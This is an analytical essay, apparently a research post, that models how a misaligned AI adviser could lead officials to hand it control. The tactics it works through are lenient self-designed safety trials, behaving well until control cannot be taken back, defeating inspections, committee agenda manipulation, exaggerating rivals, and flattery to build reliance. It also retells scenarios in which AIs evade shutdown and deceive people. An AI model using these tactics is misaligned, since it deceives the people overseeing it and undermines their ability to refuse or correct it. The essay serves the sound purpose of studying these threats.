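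Emirati officials say people will stay in charge. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the cabinet's secretary-general said that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human" (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026). A federal decree-law now requires this. The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) reports that people must review whatever AI decides or recommends, and that the law bars AI from taking over public bodies' functions or making their decisions.

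Anyone who wanted to hand a federal ministry's powers to an AI would therefore have to get the law changed first, so a takeover would require one more decision. But the ban mainly protects formal control. Effective control depends on how officials carry out the reviews, and an official who glances at each recommendation and approves them all could claim to have reviewed them. The government is also in a hurry. Middle East AI News mentions an AI system for regulation, approved in April 2025, that is supposed to make law-making up to 70 per cent faster, and careful human review would use up some of the time saved. Reviewers may not have enough time to find a mistake, or much to gain personally by reporting one.

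## Calculating when a self-interested person would approve a transfer of power

None of the officials in these studies had to give up their own power, so the results can't show how sure an energy minister would have to be before signing the order to close the control room. We can calculate this for a minister who weighs gains against losses and believes what the evidence supports, though real ministers only sometimes do this.

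Suppose that, compared with refusing, the minister gains G from the order if the AI is safe and loses L if it isn't. Both amounts include anything the minister cares about, from lower electricity bills to re-election. If p is the probability that the AI is safe, signing brings pG − (1 − p)L on average. That is zero or more when

p ≥ L / (G + L)

and the fraction on the right is the minister's acceptance threshold. If the gain and the loss are equal, the threshold is 0.5, so the minister signs when the AI is at least as likely to be safe as not. If the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 0.9.

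Doctors reason the same way about treatment. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces this idea to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. *How do physicians decide to treat* gives the example of a sore throat. The doctor can't be certain that the infection is streptococcal, but prescribes an antibiotic once that seems likely enough. The threshold is low because a short course of antibiotics usually does little harm. Closing a control room is more like major surgery, where the threshold is higher because a mistake does serious harm and is hard to undo.

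The same AI can therefore be good enough for one task and not for another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on handing tasks to AI agents, defines reputation as an agent's public history of reliability, and trust as a private threshold that depends on the task. An agent with an excellent reputation may still fall short of that threshold when the stakes are high. A minister who follows the AI's forecasts every day can refuse to let it run the grid without being inconsistent, as the critics would expect.

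The formula assumes that the minister gains something if the AI is safe. A minister asked to abolish the ministry may lose whether or not the AI is safe. A self-interested minister would then refuse even if certain of the AI's safety, so a better record would not help the adviser. To win approval, the adviser would have to change what the minister stands to gain or lose.

### How far an adviser can push someone who knows its methods

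Suppose now that the AI wants the order signed whether or not it is safe, and that the minister knows this. Such an adviser can still have a lot of influence, as Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion*. In their example, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted. The judge initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate but has to report the results in full. If the prosecutor chooses the investigation that produces the most convictions, the judge convicts 60 per cent of the time, despite knowing that only 30 per cent of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

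An AI, or the company behind it, could do the same by designing its own safety trial. Suppose 100 ministers each consider a different AI, and 30 of the AIs are safe. All 30 safe AIs pass the trial, but it is lenient enough that 30 of the 70 unsafe ones pass too. Half of the 60 that pass are safe, so a minister whose AI passes puts the probability that it is safe at 0.5. If the threshold is 0.5, the minister signs. If the trial were any easier, the probability after a pass would be below 0.5, and nobody would sign.

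The general limit follows from a fact about probabilities. Before the trial, the minister has some probability that the AI is safe, called the prior. The result may raise or lower it, but the average over all possible results has to equal the prior, because a minister who expected the trial to raise the probability on average should have raised it already. Every approval needs a probability at least as high as the threshold, so the approval rate multiplied by the threshold can't be more than the prior. This gives

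highest approval rate = prior / threshold

up to a maximum of 100 per cent. Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved that no other way of communicating gets the adviser more than this from a rational listener who understands how it behaves.

| Prior probability that the AI is safe | Loss compared with gain | Threshold | Highest approval rate | Unsafe AIs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Equal | 0.5 | 60% | 43% |
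| 0.3 | Nine times as large | 0.9 | 33% | 5% |
| 0.8 | Nine times as large | 0.9 | 89% | 44% |
| 0.9 | Nine times as large | 0.9 | 100% | 100% |

The last column matters most for a takeover by a misaligned AI. When the prior is 0.3, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the share of unsafe AIs that are approved from 43 to 5 per cent. But a minister with the same 0.9 threshold and a more optimistic prior of 0.8 could approve 44 per cent of them, whether or not the optimism is justified. A minister with a prior of 0.9 would sign without any trial, so the adviser does best not to offer one. The earlier illustration of ten approvals assumed that each had a 90 per cent chance of being given. Someone with a threshold of 0.9 would need a prior of at least 0.81 to approve that often.

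When the gain and the loss are equal, ministers get nothing from the advice on average. Of the 60 approvals, 30 bring a gain and 30 a loss, so ministers who refused every order would do just as well. A strict trial that only the 30 safe AIs could pass would have brought 30 gains and no losses. The gains and losses also cancel at a threshold of 0.9, because the adviser makes the trial only just strict enough for ministers to approve an AI that passes.

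These ministers know that the trial was lenient and are right about the odds, so nobody has deceived them. A misaligned AI could therefore win some approvals from well-informed people by controlling which tests they see, if they have low thresholds or high priors.

### What gets through when the adviser can say anything

The 60 per cent depends on the adviser having to report the results truthfully. Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples of rules that might force it to, such as the American requirement that prosecutors disclose evidence that helps the accused, or the requirement to register medical trials before enrolling patients. Without such a rule, safe and unsafe AIs alike will claim to be safe, so the claim carries no information, and a minister with a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5 always refuses. An AI that wants approval whether or not it is safe may therefore benefit from strict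 rules on reporting, as long as it still designs the trials.

According to *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), an adviser that can repeat an experiment and disclose only the best result can sometimes do as well as one that has to report every result. The listener in that model expects this selection and allows for it.

Many decisions are also a matter of degree. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser that knows more than the decision-maker, wants a somewhat different decision and can say anything without penalty. Crawford and Sobel found that the adviser gives only a rough indication of what it knows, but can be more precise when its interests are closer to the decision-maker's.

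A game theory lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare works through a simple version. To apply it to the grid, suppose the right share of decisions to automate could be anything from 0 to 1, and the minister thinks every value is equally likely. The AI knows the right share but always wants 0.1 more. If the minister believed the AI's figures, the AI would add 0.1 to each one, so the minister can't take them at face value.

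The AI can still credibly say whether the right share is "low", meaning below 0.3, or "high". The minister then chooses the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the right share is exactly 0.3, the AI prefers 0.4, halfway between those two choices, so it is indifferent between the words. If the right share is lower, "high" would lead to more automation than even the AI prefers. If the AI's preferred share exceeds the minister's by b, the dividing line is at 1/2 − 2b. The "low" range shrinks as b grows. Once b reaches 1/4, that range disappears and the minister can learn nothing from the AI's advice.

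A misaligned AI that wanted as much control as possible would be far past that point, and its advice alone shouldn't persuade a minister who knew what it wanted. But *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) shows that an adviser with more than one request has another option. In the paper's example, a think tank wants a lawmaker to pass one of two reforms, and values the second twice as much as the first. One reform is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if at least 75 per cent sure it is good, so without advice neither passes.

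The think tank recommends the second reform, its favourite, whenever that reform is good, and a third of the time when it is bad. Otherwise it recommends the first, which is always good in those cases. The lawmaker always follows a recommendation of the first reform, and half the time follows a recommendation of the second. Overall, a reform passes two times out of three. An AI that would settle for control of either the grid or the water supply might gain credibility in the same way, by sometimes recommending the one it wants less.

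Advisers who expect to be consulted again have a reputation to protect, but that may not be enough to keep them honest. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) presents a two-round model in which an AI says how confident it is about a task and earns a fee if the user hands the task over. Complete honesty can't last in this model, because users who expected honest reports would blame every failure on bad luck, and the AI could then bluff without damaging its reputation. When users trust the AI more, they excuse failures more readily, so it can bluff more often.

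Arghal and colleagues then gave the AI's role to a language model and told it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail. They calculated that users who took the reports at face value would lose 68 per cent of what they could have gained from an honest AI. About 71 per cent of that loss came from information missing from the reports, so even users who knew how the model bluffed could not have recovered it. The users were simulated, but the result suggests that knowing an adviser exaggerates only partly protects people.

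### Why a good record may prove nothing

The limit on approvals holds only if ministers know how the adviser behaves. In the example with 100 AIs, ministers knew that 30 of the 70 unsafe ones would pass the trial. If they had wrongly believed that only safe AIs could pass, the adviser could have made the trial so easy that all 100 passed, and every minister would have approved the transfer.

A long track record can mislead people in the same way. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, describes how someone whose motives are uncertain becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and when that person would benefit from exploiting this credibility. A misaligned AI could follow this strategy by acting exactly like a safe one until people can no longer take back control.

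Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what such a record is worth:

odds of safety after the record = odds before × (chance of this record from a safe AI / chance of this record from a misaligned AI)

With a prior of 0.3, the odds that the AI is safe are 3 to 7. A misaligned AI that is waiting for the right time to act is as likely as an equally skilled safe one to make 1,000 forecasts without a serious error. The fraction in brackets is therefore 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 7, so the 1,000 good forecasts in the earlier example should not have reassured the minister.

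Suppose the minister assumes that a misaligned AI would look suspicious in 1 per cent of its forecasts and that a safe one never would. By the same formula, 303 clean forecasts raise the probability of safety from 0.3 to 0.9, and 1,000 raise it to 99.99 per cent. If misaligned AIs wait, ministers who reason like this will approve all 100 AIs, including the 70 misaligned ones, even with a threshold of 0.9, for which the limit was 33 approvals. They calculate correctly from a wrong assumption about how a misaligned AI behaves.

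Even a little doubt about that assumption can change the minister's decision. If the minister thinks that one in ten misaligned AIs would wait, then out of 100 AIs, 7 patient misaligned ones will have records as good as those of the 30 safe ones. As the record gets longer, the probability that the AI is safe levels off at 30 out of 37, or 81 per cent. A minister whose threshold is 0.5 would still sign, but one whose threshold is 0.9 would sign only if fewer than about one in 21 misaligned AIs would wait. The more cautious minister's decision therefore depends on how common patience is among misaligned AIs, which the minister can't learn from the forecasts.

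Handing over control one district at a time exposes an AI that seizes whatever it can get. But an AI that values control of the whole grid 50 times as much as control of one district does better to wait if it has more than a 2 per cent chance of getting the whole grid later.

### Evidence that could tell them apart

To learn whether the AI is misaligned, the minister needs evidence of a kind that a safe AI would be more likely to produce than a misaligned one. Santos-Grueiro (2026) proved in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that no finite set of behavioural tests can determine whether an AI is aligned if AIs can detect signs of testing and adjust to them. Good results show only that the AI complies under test conditions, as would an aligned AI or a misaligned one that recognises the test. Santos-Grueiro argues that evaluators need information beyond the AI's inputs and outputs, such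 as signals from inside the model.

Behavioural tests could still help if the AI couldn't tell it was being tested. Engineers might, for example, convince it that the control room had closed while they secretly kept the ability to overrule it. A misaligned AI that had been waiting for the closure might then act while people could still stop it, though one that suspected a trick could keep waiting.

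Suppose 95 per cent of safe AIs would pass such a test, and 20 per cent of misaligned ones. A pass multiplies the odds of safety by 4.75, which raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.67. That meets a threshold of 0.5 but not one of 0.9. Passing a second, equally good and independent test would raise the probability to just over 0.9. Another fake closure probably wouldn't be independent, because an AI that recognised the first as fake might well recognise the next. Inspecting the model's internal workings would be a better second test, as long as the AI didn't help build the inspection tool. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 builds the tool itself, so a misaligned AI is as sure to pass as a safe one, and a pass should not change the odds.

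## Checking whether advice can make each transfer pay for the person who approves it

Tests and inspections change the minister's estimate of how likely the AI is to be safe. An adviser could also try to lower the minister's threshold for approving a transfer. Judges and presidents often reject advice that goes against what they want, so a capable adviser might avoid giving such advice and instead look for, and recommend, a version of each transfer that leaves the person approving it better off.

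*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a post from early 2026, started the online debate about technical advisers and contains much of this argument. It argues that it will be "completely in your interest to trust what the AI says", so the common picture of a persuasive AI as a salesman is wrong. In its example, a politician ignores an AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill. The state then has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, the politician's approval rating collapses, and the AI works for hours to help limit the damage. After that, the politician listens to the AI. Politicians who stay suspicious work more slowly and lose to those who don't. When the AI wants something specific, it can say that the request will help the politician's voters and chances of re-election.

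But trusting an AI can benefit a politician overall even if not every recommendation does. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, and following 999 of them gains the politician one point each, while following the other one loses 500. A politician who follows them all ends up with 499 points, compared with zero for ignoring them all. A politician who recognises the bad one and refuses it gets 999. According to the post, most politicians would probably not recognise it. In the post's main example, the AI falsely tells a politician that a long-serving human adviser is working against them, citing a fabricated think-tank report and fake emails from voters. Believing this harms the politician, so the example shows deception rather than beneficial advice.

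An adviser can honestly recommend a transfer only if the approver really gains from it. That gain may come at other people's expense or from not falling behind a rival. The adviser may also divide a large loss into steps that each look better than refusing, or find either a person who would lose nothing by approving or a proposal that involves no loss.

### Gains for the approver, losses for other people

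Suppose letting an AI run the grid would bring the country a gain of 1 if the AI is safe and a loss of 9 if it isn't. A minister who weighed these as the country does would want to be 90 per cent sure that the AI is safe before approving it. Now suppose the minister personally receives the whole gain, perhaps as credit for lower bills just before an election, but bears only a ninth of the loss. The minister's gain and loss are then both 1, so being 50 per cent sure is enough, and an adviser that designs its own trials can get many more unsafe AIs approved.

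The threshold falls only if the minister's share of the loss is smaller than the minister's share of the gain. A minister who bore only a ninth of the loss but also received only a ninth of the gain would still want to be 90 per cent sure. An adviser would therefore look for plans with an early gain that voters credit to the minister and a later loss that falls on strangers or the minister's successor. It could describe these plans truthfully, and human advisers have long been finding them.

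Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, describes leaders with a strong interest in approving transfers of control to AI. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. A president who replaces them with AI systems that follow presidential orders no longer has to worry about refusals. In one of the report's scenarios, a popular president does this across the executive branch and allows only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts let it go ahead. A president could want this without planning a coup, because obedient staff are also useful for ordinary purposes.

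The evidence that people resist giving up power doesn't apply to this president, who is gaining it. The president would already want the plan that the AI recommended. But if the AI is misaligned, the president may only have gained the power on its behalf. Forethought expects that a coup aided by a deceptively misaligned AI might succeed for a while, until the AI turned on the people who staged it.

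Approvers can't leave all of the loss to others if they might die too. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the people who approved the transfers die along with nearly everyone else. Even a completely selfish minister who thought extinction was the likely result of a misaligned AI would have a high threshold for approving, because their own death would be a huge loss to them, though a tiny share of humanity's. The threshold is lower for a minister who expects something milder, such as blackouts under a later government. It is also lower for a leader who expects to be overthrown next month anyway, because approving loses them only what they would have kept by refusing.

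In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, an October 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, the chief executive of OpenBrain fears that the government will nationalise his company or push him aside. He asks an unmonitored copy of Agent-3 whether it could make all the company's AIs secretly loyal to him. It thinks so, and he becomes more convinced as they discuss the plan. In August 2027 he tells it to go ahead.

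Advice makes the plan attractive to the chief executive, who is the only person in the story to approve a transfer of power knowing what it does. Everyone else who approves one is deceived. The employees who give him the access he needs think they are helping to investigate spies. When the President later merges OpenBrain's American rivals into it, he thinks he is protecting the country's lead over China. Both decisions seem to benefit the people who make them, but neither the employees nor the President would knowingly have put one man in charge of everything.

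Even he benefits from the plan only if the AI really is loyal, which the scenario assumes. The AI Futures Project points out that an AI serving the chief executive and an AI exploiting him would look basically the same from outside. It suggests he might have to be "unreasonably confident" to go ahead, and that this might deter people like him. Whether the risk deters him depends on how much he wants power. If ruling the world is worth four times as much to him as everything he could lose, his threshold is only 0.2. The risk would be a much stronger deterrent to a chief executive who is content with being rich and famous.

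### Approving because a rival might

In a simple example, the leaders of two equally strong countries, A and B, each decide whether to let an AI run the armed forces without human approval. If both refuse, each country has 50 points, which stand for its influence in the world. If only one country approves and its AI is safe, its faster forces give it 80 points and leave the other with 20. If both approve and both AIs are safe, each country again has 50.

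But each AI has a 20 per cent chance of being misaligned, and one misaligned AI leaves both countries with nothing. A country that approves alone can expect 80 × 0.8 = 64 points, and its rival 20 × 0.8 = 16. If both approve, the chance that both AIs are safe is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so each country can expect 50 × 0.64 = 32 points.

| | B refuses | B approves |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 16, B gets 64 |
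| A approves | A gets 64, B gets 16 | A gets 32, B gets 32 |

A does better by approving whether B refuses (64 points instead of 50) or approves (32 instead of 16). The same is true for B, so both approve and get 32 points each, although both would have preferred the 50 they would get if both refused. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Both leaders have judged the AI correctly and know that they are accepting a 36 per cent chance of losing everything.

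A higher risk of misalignment changes what the leaders should do. With the same points, a leader whose rival refuses should approve only if at least 62.5 per cent sure that the country's own AI is safe. If the rival approves, that threshold falls to 40 per cent. Between those two figures, the decision depends on how likely each leader thinks the other is to approve. If each AI has a 40 per cent chance of being misaligned, approving and refusing are equally good for a leader who sees a 25 per cent chance that the rival will approve. If the chance of misalignment is 50 per cent, the leader would have to be 80 per cent sure that the rival will approve for approving to be as good as refusing.

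An adviser that wanted approval could therefore talk about the rival instead of its own safety. An honest adviser could do this only if the rival was likely to approve, but a dishonest one could exaggerate, as the AIs on both sides do in *AI 2027*.

Officials can reason like this without prompting from an AI. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes a memo from January 2026 in which the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told commanders that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins". He added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". By "alignment" he may have meant the aims of the AI systems, or only agreement between his department's offices. The memo, from what is now the Department of War (2026), requires the teams running its leading AI projects to show progress every month and to have users demonstrate a first version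 within six months. It gave each military department and combatant command 30 days to choose at least three projects of its own to follow them.

Choosing three projects is a much smaller step than giving up control of an army. Still, the memo is a real example of leaders treating delay as the greater danger, and a human official made the argument. If rivalry is strong enough to make leaders transfer power, an AI adviser may make little difference.

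The leaders could escape the dilemma through a treaty, but its terms would depend on how dangerous they think the AI is. When the risk of misalignment is 20 per cent, a leader who can see that the rival has refused still gains 14 points by approving, so the treaty would need both inspections and a penalty worth more than 14 points. When the risk is between 37.5 and 60 per cent, neither leader wants to approve alone, so reliable inspections might be enough. Honest warnings about misalignment could therefore help even leaders who care only about beating each other.

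### Agreeing to one small step at a time

Rivalry can also make each small transfer in a long series look sensible. Suppose a leader loses 5 per cent of their remaining control each time they approve a transfer, and 8 per cent each time they refuse, because rivals who approved get further ahead. Approving is better every time, but the leader is left with about 36 per cent of the original control after 20 approvals and about 5 per cent after 60.

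Foresight doesn't help much here. A leader who refused every time would have 19 per cent left after 20 steps and less than 1 per cent after 60. A way to stop the process would help. If the leader could end it for good by accepting a single loss of 30 per cent, doing so would be better than approving seven or more further steps. But someone who expects to leave office after four steps will lose only about 19 per cent by approving them all, so it makes sense to leave stopping the process to a successor, who can reason in the same way.

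Political scientists have studied this problem in disputes over land. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon, 1996) models two states that share a territory. In each period, one state announces a new border, and the other either accepts it or goes to war. Land is valuable in itself, and having more of it also makes a state more likely to win a war. Both states understand that every concession therefore makes the next demand harder to resist.

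It might seem that the state under pressure should fight over the first field. In Fearon's model it gives way, because the other state demands so little that a war would cost more than the concession, even after allowing for the weaker position that follows. Next time, the same thing happens. If a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land, the share it gives up in each period is

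c × (1 − δ)²

where c is what a war would cost it and δ is how much it values the next period compared with the present one. If a war costs as much as a year's control of the whole territory is worth, and each year counts for 90 per cent as much as the year before, the state gives up 1 per cent of the territory every year. Starting with half, it has nothing left after about 50 years. A more patient state, for which each year counts for 95 per cent as much as the last, gives up a quarter of a per cent at a time and lasts about 200 years.

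The state is less willing to give up land because land affects future power. If land had no military value, the same state, with δ at 90 per cent, would give up 10 per cent of the territory at once, but nothing more after that.

Fearon also found conditions under which the concessions stop. In this example, if an extra 10 per cent of the land adds only five percentage points to a state's chance of winning, the state making demands ends up with 70 per cent of the territory and the border stays there. Concessions can also end in war if one small piece of land brings a jump in military strength. A state might fight to keep a river that protects its capital, provided its rival would rather go to war than leave the border where it is.

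Closing the control room would bring a sudden jump of this kind in the AI's power. A minister who understood this might refuse to close it, even after agreeing to everything else. An AI that wanted to avoid a refusal could instead leave the room open and recommend retiring one team of engineers a year. Eventually the last team that could restart the grid by hand would retire, and the minister might not notice that this retirement mattered more than the others.

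A state in Fearon's model gives way because refusing means war. If c is zero, the state loses nothing by refusing and never gives up any land. But an adviser with no formal power can't start a war, and a minister who refuses its recommendation loses only whatever benefit the transfer would have brought. Dividing a transfer into small steps therefore doesn't make people approve it unless something else makes refusing harmful to them. In the example with the 8 per cent loss, rivals make refusing harmful, and dependence could do so too after the first few steps.

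### Choosing whom to ask and what to propose

If one person refuses an AI adviser, it can try someone else. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario about competing AI companies, the American government concludes that Agent-4 is probably misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down. Agent-4 has already arranged for copies of itself to escape and publishes the files anyone would need to run it. It then writes to the leaders of several dozen other countries.

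Agent-4 tells other countries that the United States plans to dominate the world and will soon leave them behind. It says that running it on their own computers can put them on a level with the United States, and that they can switch it off whenever they like. It also mentions to leaders who might be tempted that it could be useful for personal and political gain. The United States threatens sanctions and offers a safer AI in return for inspections. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, refuse the inspections and start using Agent-4 for minor tasks. As tensions rise, many countries put Agent-4 in charge of aiming drones and missiles.

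Agent-4's odds depend heavily on whether it needs particular leaders to agree or can rely on any of them. Suppose 40 leaders each have a 10 per cent chance of agreeing, independently of one another. If Agent-4 needs ten particular leaders to agree, it succeeds about once in ten billion attempts. If it needs any one of the 40, it succeeds 98.5 per cent of the time, and if it needs any five, 37 per cent of the time. The least willing person matters only if the adviser can't replace that person's approval with somebody else's.

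The leaders most willing to hand over control may have the least to offer the adviser. In the scenario, leaders agree partly because they have no advanced AI of their own, while the United States and its closest allies, which have most of the world's computing power, refuse. Even with China's AI on its side, Agent-4 estimates only a 10 per cent chance of taking over, and the two AIs eventually settle for a deal. Agent-4 also doesn't depend on honest offers. It lies about why the Americans shut it down, helps criminal gangs so that governments will want its help against crime, and hacks into the weapons of countries that won't hand them over.

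An adviser can also choose between proposals that are equally good for the approver. Suppose the energy minister has to pick one of five control systems with the same price and reliability, and only one of them lets the AI approve its own software updates. If the AI recommends that one, the minister has no personal reason to refuse, so reliance on the advice could be enough to transfer control. A ministry could guard against this by adopting a rule that when two options are equally good, it takes the one that leaves more control with people, and it would lose nothing by following the rule if the options really are equal.

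An adviser can use a different tactic on a committee, because it doesn't need to please every member. Suppose three ministers, A, B and C, share 100 units of control over a country's infrastructure and decide by majority vote. An AI drafts the proposals, and each minister votes for any proposal that leaves them with more control than they have now.

| | A | B | C | AI | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
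| At the start | 33 | 33 | 34 | 0 | |
| After the first vote | 34 | 34 | 0 | 32 | A and B |
| After the second vote | 0 | 35 | 1 | 64 | B and C |
| After the third vote | 1 | 0 | 2 | 97 | A and C |

Every vote makes two of the ministers better off, and after three votes the AI has 97 units. These ministers are very short-sighted, and A would surely have voted differently if A had guessed what was coming. But foresight may not be enough to protect a committee. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda setter who puts a series of proposals to a vote and adapts each to the result of the last. The voters are sophisticated, and the agenda setter can't commit to future proposals. If the range of possible policies is wide enough, as it is in problems about how to divide something, the agenda setter still always gets their favourite outcome,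 whatever the starting point.

An adviser has no right to put anything to a vote, but it gains much the same power if the committee chair always puts its recommendations to a vote in the order it suggests. A veto for each minister would have stopped the AI in the example at the first vote, because C loses everything in that vote.

### Why people might still refuse

People who can see where a series of steps leads may refuse to take the first one. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin illustrated this in 2012 with an elite that rules through an absolute monarchy. The elite would be better off under a constitutional monarchy if it could be sure of stopping there, because the middle class would feel secure enough to invest. But the middle class would then be able to bring in full democracy, and the elite would lose its privileges. If the elite cares enough about the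 future, it therefore keeps the absolute monarchy.

Whether reform benefits the elite depends on the time horizon. Suppose the elite gets 5 points a year under absolute monarchy, 7 under constitutional monarchy and 2 under democracy, and that democracy replaces constitutional monarchy after one year. Reform then gives the elite 7 points instead of 5 over one year, 9 instead of 10 over two years, and 15 instead of 25 over five. The same reasoning could apply to an energy minister deciding whether to sign an order that keeps the engineers on standby for only the first year. The minister gains from signing if about to retire, but not if hoping to stay for five years.

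Foresight protects the elite because it can keep things as they are without harming itself, and nobody can outvote it. Fearon's states and sophisticated voters also see what is coming, but they still lose, because a state can refuse only by fighting a war and a voter may be in the minority. So foresight should protect a minister who has a veto and could manage without the AI for a while. It offers much less protection to a minister who is worried about a rival or has already let the engineers go.

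The people who would bear the loss can also object. How much they achieve depends partly on how many people share the loss. If an order exposes 60 million people to a total loss of £900 million, or £15 each, few of them will campaign against it, while a company that stands to gain £100 million will lobby hard for it. Engineers who would lose their jobs have more reason to fight, and they can strike until the control room closes. Forethought warns that strikes may stop working once AI can replace the strikers, so objections are most useful early.

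Objectors with a lot at stake are also easy to dismiss. In the AI Futures Project's story about the chief executive, the heads of rival companies suspect that OpenBrain's AI, Agent-5, is secretly loyal to him, and they persuade the government to let their own AIs examine it. Agent-5 recognises the tests and defeats them. The rival executives still aren't convinced, and officials attribute their complaints to envy. The executives are envious, but their suspicion about Agent-5's loyalty is also correct.

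Forethought is more hopeful about what powerful people could do together. Before anyone knows who will get the chance to seize power, even the most powerful leaders have good reason to want rules against it. Suppose ten leaders are equally likely to get the chance, and the winner would gain 5 points while the others lose 1 each. Without rules, each leader would lose 0.4 points on average, so all ten should support the rules. Once a leader knows they will be the winner, they can gain 5 points by breaking the rules. The rules therefore have to be in place, and hard to remove, before an adviser can tell a particular leader that the chance has come.

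Other AIs might expose what the adviser is doing. The forum post gives reasons to doubt that this would be decisive. The other AI would have to want to expose the lie and be able to do so. People who hear two AIs accuse each other might trust one, lose faith in both, or treat the dispute as an ordinary AI mistake. In the 2026 scenario, an honest AI called Elara-3 examines Agent-4 and becomes increasingly sure that it is misaligned. Agent-4 has altered its own records and casts doubt on Elara-3, so human experts find the results ambiguous. The President shuts Agent-4 down anyway, despite the risk of falling behind China.

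Revealing the truth helps when approvers have been deceived, because they may change their minds. It helps much less when the approver already knows the truth and gains from the transfer. For example, telling a president that an obedient AI workforce would weaken the courts is no use if the president wants that, so the warning has to reach the judges while they can still act on it.

The hardest transfers to make attractive are those that remove the approver's own position. An AI could recommend that a minister abolish the ministry, and could promise the minister a well-paid post afterwards. That promise would be an inducement rather than advice, and it might not be worth much, because the minister could not enforce it once the ministry had gone. A sensible minister would therefore want the payment in advance. States face the same problem when they give up land in return for peace. Powell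 (2006) connects disputes of this kind, such as the one over Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938, with wars that states start because they expect to be weaker later.

It may be easier to let the minister keep the job but take away its power. In the story about the chief executive, the President of the United States keeps the title. When China wants to divide up the Earth and space, its diplomats settle the terms with the chief executive, and the two presidents then meet to shake hands. A president who mainly enjoys the office and its ceremonies loses little, but one who wants to make the decisions loses nearly everything and would probably agree only if the adviser could hide what was happening until it was too late to object.

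## Testing whether people can still refuse after long reliance

After ten years of following an AI's recommendations, a minister who can legally veto them might be unable to do so in practice. The minister might have stopped considering refusal out of habit, or the ministry might have lost the skills to run the grid without the AI. A minister could break the habit in an afternoon, but training new engineers would take years, so we need separate evidence about each problem.

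### How an adviser could build up reliance

Oberman (2026) models this habit mathematically in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*. In each round, a person makes one decision, and an AI that can only talk recommends what to do. The person follows the recommendation with some probability, which is their level of reliance, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. At zero reliance the AI's messages have no effect, and at 100 per cent the AI makes every decision, although the person still carries it out.

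The level changes from one round to the next:

reliance next round = (1 − d) × reliance now + g × (1 − reliance now)

Here g is how quickly the AI's messages build reliance, and d is how quickly reliance fades. Growth slows as reliance rises, because g applies only to the part of the person's behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice. If g is 1 per cent and d is zero, someone at 20 per cent rises to 20.8 per cent, but someone at 80 per cent rises only to 80.2 per cent. If g and d are both 1 per cent, reliance eventually settles at 50 per cent.

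The AI chooses between two kinds of message. It can give the most helpful answer it has, which builds no reliance, or it can send something flattering or engaging that is slightly less useful but builds reliance. The person rates every message, and the AI tries to earn as much approval as possible over time:

approval = quality of the message + a × reliance

The last term is included because a person who already defers to the AI questions its answers less and so rates the same answer higher. A flattering message therefore gets the AI less approval now but a little more in every later round.

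Oberman assumes this bonus instead of measuring it. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations offers some support, since users rated conversations in which they might have been handing over their judgement above average. But it doesn't show that reliance caused the higher ratings.

The AI in this model optimizes for good ratings, not power, and reliance happens to bring good ratings. It also doesn't need to steer the person. If it always recommended what the person was going to do anyway, they would lose nothing from day to day, but they would be no better able to resist if the recommendations changed.

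### Why building reliance pays in 16 rounds but not in 15

In the paper's numerical example, the approval weight a is 1, a flattering message reduces approval by 0.1, g is 0.01 and reliance does not fade. The discount factor is 0.95, so approval in the next round counts for 95 per cent as much as approval now. The person starts each session with no reliance.

A flattering message in the first round lowers the AI's total reward by 0.1. It also raises reliance by one percentage point, which adds 0.01 to the approval in each later round. In a session of 15 rounds, the 14 later rounds add about 0.097 after discounting, slightly less than the 0.1 lost. A sixteenth round raises this gain to about 0.102. If a reset wipes out all reliance at the end of each session, the AI never flatters anyone in sessions of 15 rounds but does in sessions of 16.

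In a 16-round session, only the first flattering message gains the AI at least as much as it loses, so reliance gets no higher than 1 per cent. By the same calculation, an AI with 50-round sessions would flatter for the first 27 rounds and raise reliance to about 24 per cent.

With no resets, the first flattering message eventually gains the AI 0.19, nearly twice the 0.1 it loses by sending it. Later messages gain less because less of the person's behaviour is left to influence. At reliance r, the gain is 0.19 × (1 − r), which falls to 0.1 when r is about 47 per cent. Reliance reaches that level after 64 rounds, and from then on the AI gives its most helpful answers. An inspector who arrived in round 65 would see no flattery, but the person would be following nearly half of the AI's recommendations.

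Much depends on how far ahead the AI looks. The table keeps the other numbers the same.

| Discount factor | Shortest session in which building reliance pays | Reliance at which it stops paying, without resets | Rounds to get there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | It never pays | None | None |
| 0.95 | 16 rounds | 47% | 64 |
| 0.99 | 12 rounds | 90% | 229 |

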